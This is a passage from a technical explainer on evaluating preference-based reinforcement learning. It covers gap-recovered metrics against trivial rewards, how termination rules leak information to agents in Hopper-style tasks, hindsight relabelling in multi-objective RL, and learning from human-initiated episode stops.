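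### How much did the learned reward add?

The following numbers are invented. An agent trained on the true reward scores 3,000, an agent trained on a learned reward scores 2,400, and the best of the trivial rewards gives a score of 1,000. The usual normalised return is $2{,}400/3{,}000 = 80\%$. This includes what the agent could have achieved without preferences. Measuring from the trivial score gives

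$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{learned} - \text{best trivial}}{\text{true} - \text{best trivial}} = \frac{2{,}400 - 1{,}000}{3{,}000 - 1{,}000} = 70\%$$

The difference is larger for a weaker method. A learned reward that led to a score of 1,100 would have a normalised return of 37% but recover only 5% of the gap. The degradation percentage used for D4RL also subtracts the best uninformative score, but it evaluates the dataset rather than a learned reward.

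The result becomes unreliable when the true reward scores only slightly higher than the trivial one. If the best trivial score were 2,800, the gap would be 200, and an error of 100 points in the learned reward's score would change the result by 50 percentage points. In that case, it is reasonable to conclude that the task cannot measure preference learning well. Choosing the best of several trivial runs also favors lucky scores, which makes the test slightly stricter than it appears.

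Researchers should report episode length alongside return, because very different behaviours can earn the same return. A Hopper that stands still for 1,000 steps scores about 1,000 from the upright bonus of 1 per step. One that hops for 300 steps and then falls scores about the same if it also earns 2.33 per step for speed. The first may have learned only to avoid ending the episode, while the second has learned to move forward but not to stay up. Gymnasium already reports the parts of Hopper's reward separately at each step, so researchers can record the upright bonus and the speed reward without calculating them. In CartPole, the return equals the episode length by default, so reporting both adds nothing.

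### Switching termination on and off

Training with a trivial reward shows what an agent can do with episode endings alone, but checking whether a learned reward would still work without them requires training with termination on and off. A study from September 2026 is a useful example, although it concerns a different kind of preference.

*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) studies agents that pursue several objectives at once. A "preference" in this paper is a set of weights on those objectives, not a comparison between segments. For a hopping robot, the weights could set how much forward speed matters relative to jump height, two of the objectives listed in the Farama Foundation's *MO-Hopper*. A single policy has to adapt to any weights it receives.

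The researchers tested hindsight relabelling, which changes the weights stored with past experience to match what the robot actually achieved. Suppose the robot receives weights that favour height but shuffles forward briefly and falls. Relabelling stores this as an attempt to go forward. The robot then trains on too narrow a range of weights and does badly on the rest.

Early falls seemed likely to make this worse. To check, the researchers trained agents on the two-objective Hopper with and without relabelling, and with and without termination, using 16 random seeds. They scored each agent by its expected utility, the average return over many sets of weights:

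$$\text{EUM} = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[w^\top G^{\pi_w}\right]$$

Here $w$ is a set of weights and $G^{\pi_w}$ lists the returns for each objective when the policy follows those weights. The effect of termination is then a difference between two differences:

$$J = \left(\text{relabelled} - \text{baseline}\right)_{\text{termination on}} - \left(\text{relabelled} - \text{baseline}\right)_{\text{termination off}}$$

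The result was $J = -105.3$, with a 95% interval from −139.9 to −66.0. Relabelling therefore lowered the score by about 105 points more when a fall could end the episode. For scale, agents without relabelling averaged 178.3 on this task in a related set of runs with termination on.

Switching termination off changes how long the robot can collect reward and what it experiences, which affects the baseline too. Subtracting the baseline within each setting removes this shared effect, so the result is more useful than a comparison of only the two relabelled agents. The researchers also used the same seeds in every condition and compared runs seed by seed, which reduces noise.

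Relabelling lowered the score by 2.86 standard deviations with termination on and by 0.51 with it off, and the interval for the second estimate included zero. But with some algorithms, relabelling also did severe damage in HalfCheetah and Swimmer, where episodes never end early, so early endings cannot be the only cause.

The outcome also depended on the relabelling formula. With an older formula that sets negative values to zero, $J$ was −14.4, with an interval from −59.1 to +34.9, too wide to show an effect in either direction. Bonin and colleagues take this as a reason to settle the formula before testing explanations. Similarly, an on/off result for one preference-learning method may not hold for another.

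They also studied the effect of short episodes without changing the environment. Using the older formula, they skipped relabelling for episodes below a minimum length. A minimum of 25 steps made no difference, 50 steps recovered a third of the lost score, and 200 steps recovered 61%. Short episodes caused much of the loss, but skipping them did not recover all of it.

### What would this test look like for preferences?

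Continuing the invented example, suppose the researchers repeat all three runs with termination off.

| Termination | True reward | Learned reward | Best trivial reward | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 3,000 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 70% |
| Off | 2,800 | 600 | 100 | 19% |

The learned reward beats the trivial one by 1,400 points with termination on and by 500 with it off. The 900-point difference comes from the combined effect of preferences and endings, and the trivial runs alone could not have revealed it. For example, the ending rule may keep the robot upright long enough for the judge to compare different ways of hopping. Turning termination off lowers the score for the true reward by only 200 points, so the longer episodes are not much harder for the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

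For this comparison to be valid, the learner must treat the time limit as a truncation when termination is off. In mujocolab, a toolkit for training robots, this happens only if the programmer registers the limit with `time_out=True`. Using environments from before version 5 can also spoil the comparison. In those versions, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid had the same bug as Hopper, so a fallen robot kept earning the upright bonus.

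A small study may also miss a real effect. In another part of their work, Bonin and colleagues calculated that four seeds were enough to reliably detect only differences of about 2.4 standard deviations or more, while 16 seeds lowered that threshold to about 1.0. They accepted a claim of "no effect" only if a separate test showed that any difference was small, and a claim of harm only if the baseline agent had learned the task. The last rule is especially useful here because if an agent trained on the true reward fails with termination off, a preference learner's failure under the same conditions is weak evidence about its reward model.

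### Reasons to keep an ending

Besides speeding up training, early endings can prevent damage to physical robots. Kobayashi's hanging robot stopped whenever a motor drew too much current, and that limit is worth keeping even if removing it would make a cleaner benchmark. Even in simulation, mujocolab includes ready-made conditions that end an episode when the robot tilts too far or drops too low.

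A robot can be stopped without telling the learner that future reward is zero. Pronovost and colleagues kept their emergency stop but recorded it as a truncation, which removed the unintended penalty. This helps with hardware, but the stop still leaks some information. The agent never sees what happens after the stop, so nothing corrects its value estimate for the final state. If that estimate is too high or too low, the agent may seek or avoid the stop for reasons unrelated to the judge.

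The developers of imitation recommend fixed-length episodes but list three cases in which it may be reasonable to override the library's check:

1. A researcher wants to measure the bias that variable-length episodes introduce.
2. A programmer wants to confirm that an algorithm still runs in such environments.
3. The ending rule is trivial and the task is complex. Their example is a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if it falls over.

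In the third case, the developers add that the side channel's existence "should of course be prominently disclosed." Only this case involves a claim about how well a method learns from preferences, so the first two need little justification. The argument for the third is reasonable, because a robot can stay on its feet for an entire episode without turning one face of the cube, so endings alone cannot explain a solved cube.

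Informative endings may still be necessary for the method to work. A robot that keeps falling over never gets far enough to practise with the cube, and a judge has nothing useful to compare. A low score for trivial rewards therefore shows that the ending rule is not enough on its own, but not that the method would work without it. This hardly matters if the aim is a working robot, because the finished system can use the same rule, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to show that preferences can replace a hand-written reward, since the ending rule is also hand-written. At least in simulation, a run with termination off can show how much the rule contributed, which readers can't learn from disclosure alone.

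Keeping the same endings for every method does not make a comparison fair either, as the opposite biases of the GAIL programs showed. If the endings have to stay, running each method with the constant rewards and the shifted rewards would show which methods benefit from the endings.

### Endings as human feedback

In some systems, people give feedback by ending the episode. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis et al., 2022) considers a passenger who stops a self-driving car because the ride is uncomfortable. The agent receives an ordinary reward for its driving and must infer from the stops what bothers the passenger.

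Their model assumes that discomfort builds up. Each action $a$ in state $s$ has a hidden cost $c(s,a)$, and the probability of a stop at step $h$ is

$$P(\text{stop}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(b - \sum_{t=1}^{h} c(s_t, a_t)\right)}$$

where $b$ sets the passenger's tolerance. If $b$ is 6, for example, the chance of a stop is 0.2% with no accumulated cost, 12% at a cost of 4 and 50% at a cost of 6. Steps without a stop are informative too, because they suggest that the costs so far are low. The researchers prove that, under this model, the error in each estimated cost shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state.

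Their practical method trains three neural networks to predict stops from recent behaviour. It gives the agent an optimistic estimate of the accumulated cost and discounts future rewards by the estimated chance of reaching them without a stop.

They tested it in a driving game in which the agent earns reward for overtaking cars on a five-lane road. In one version, a program made stops more likely as the agent collected coins, which the imagined passenger disliked. In the other, five people watched recorded driving and ended it when they felt "continual discomfort". A model trained on the resulting 512 examples of stops then played the passenger. The table shows average reward over five seeds.

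| Method | Coin version | Human version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Same, with memory of past steps | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Standard, with a fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Learned costs | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Learned costs, also subtracted from the reward | 6.0 | 11.8 |

The standard agent already had a reason to avoid stops, since each one cut off its future reward. It did much worse than the agent with learned costs because it could not see how much discomfort had built up, and memory alone did not solve this. Adjusting the discount was also important, since the agent with learned costs scored only 5.9 in the human version without it. The benefit of also subtracting the costs from the reward is less clear. Tennenholtz and colleagues write that this did not greatly affect performance in the human version, but their table shows a rise from 8.3 to 11.8.

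Tennenholtz and colleagues state that their agent learns from being stopped, and they build their method around these stops, so the source of information is not hidden. Replacing these endings with fixed-length episodes would throw away the data. The evidence for human feedback is still modest because the study used five supervisors, with a model standing in for them during training. The method also assumes that costs add up in a simple way, and the researchers warn that it could learn biased preferences or be misled by people who stop the agent in bad faith.

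A system that combined such stops with comparisons of segments would have two sources of human feedback, and its designers would need to test them separately. They could measure what the agent learns from the stops by keeping the stops and shuffling the preference labels. They could roughly measure what it learns from comparisons by keeping the labels and recording each stop as a truncation, with no penalty.
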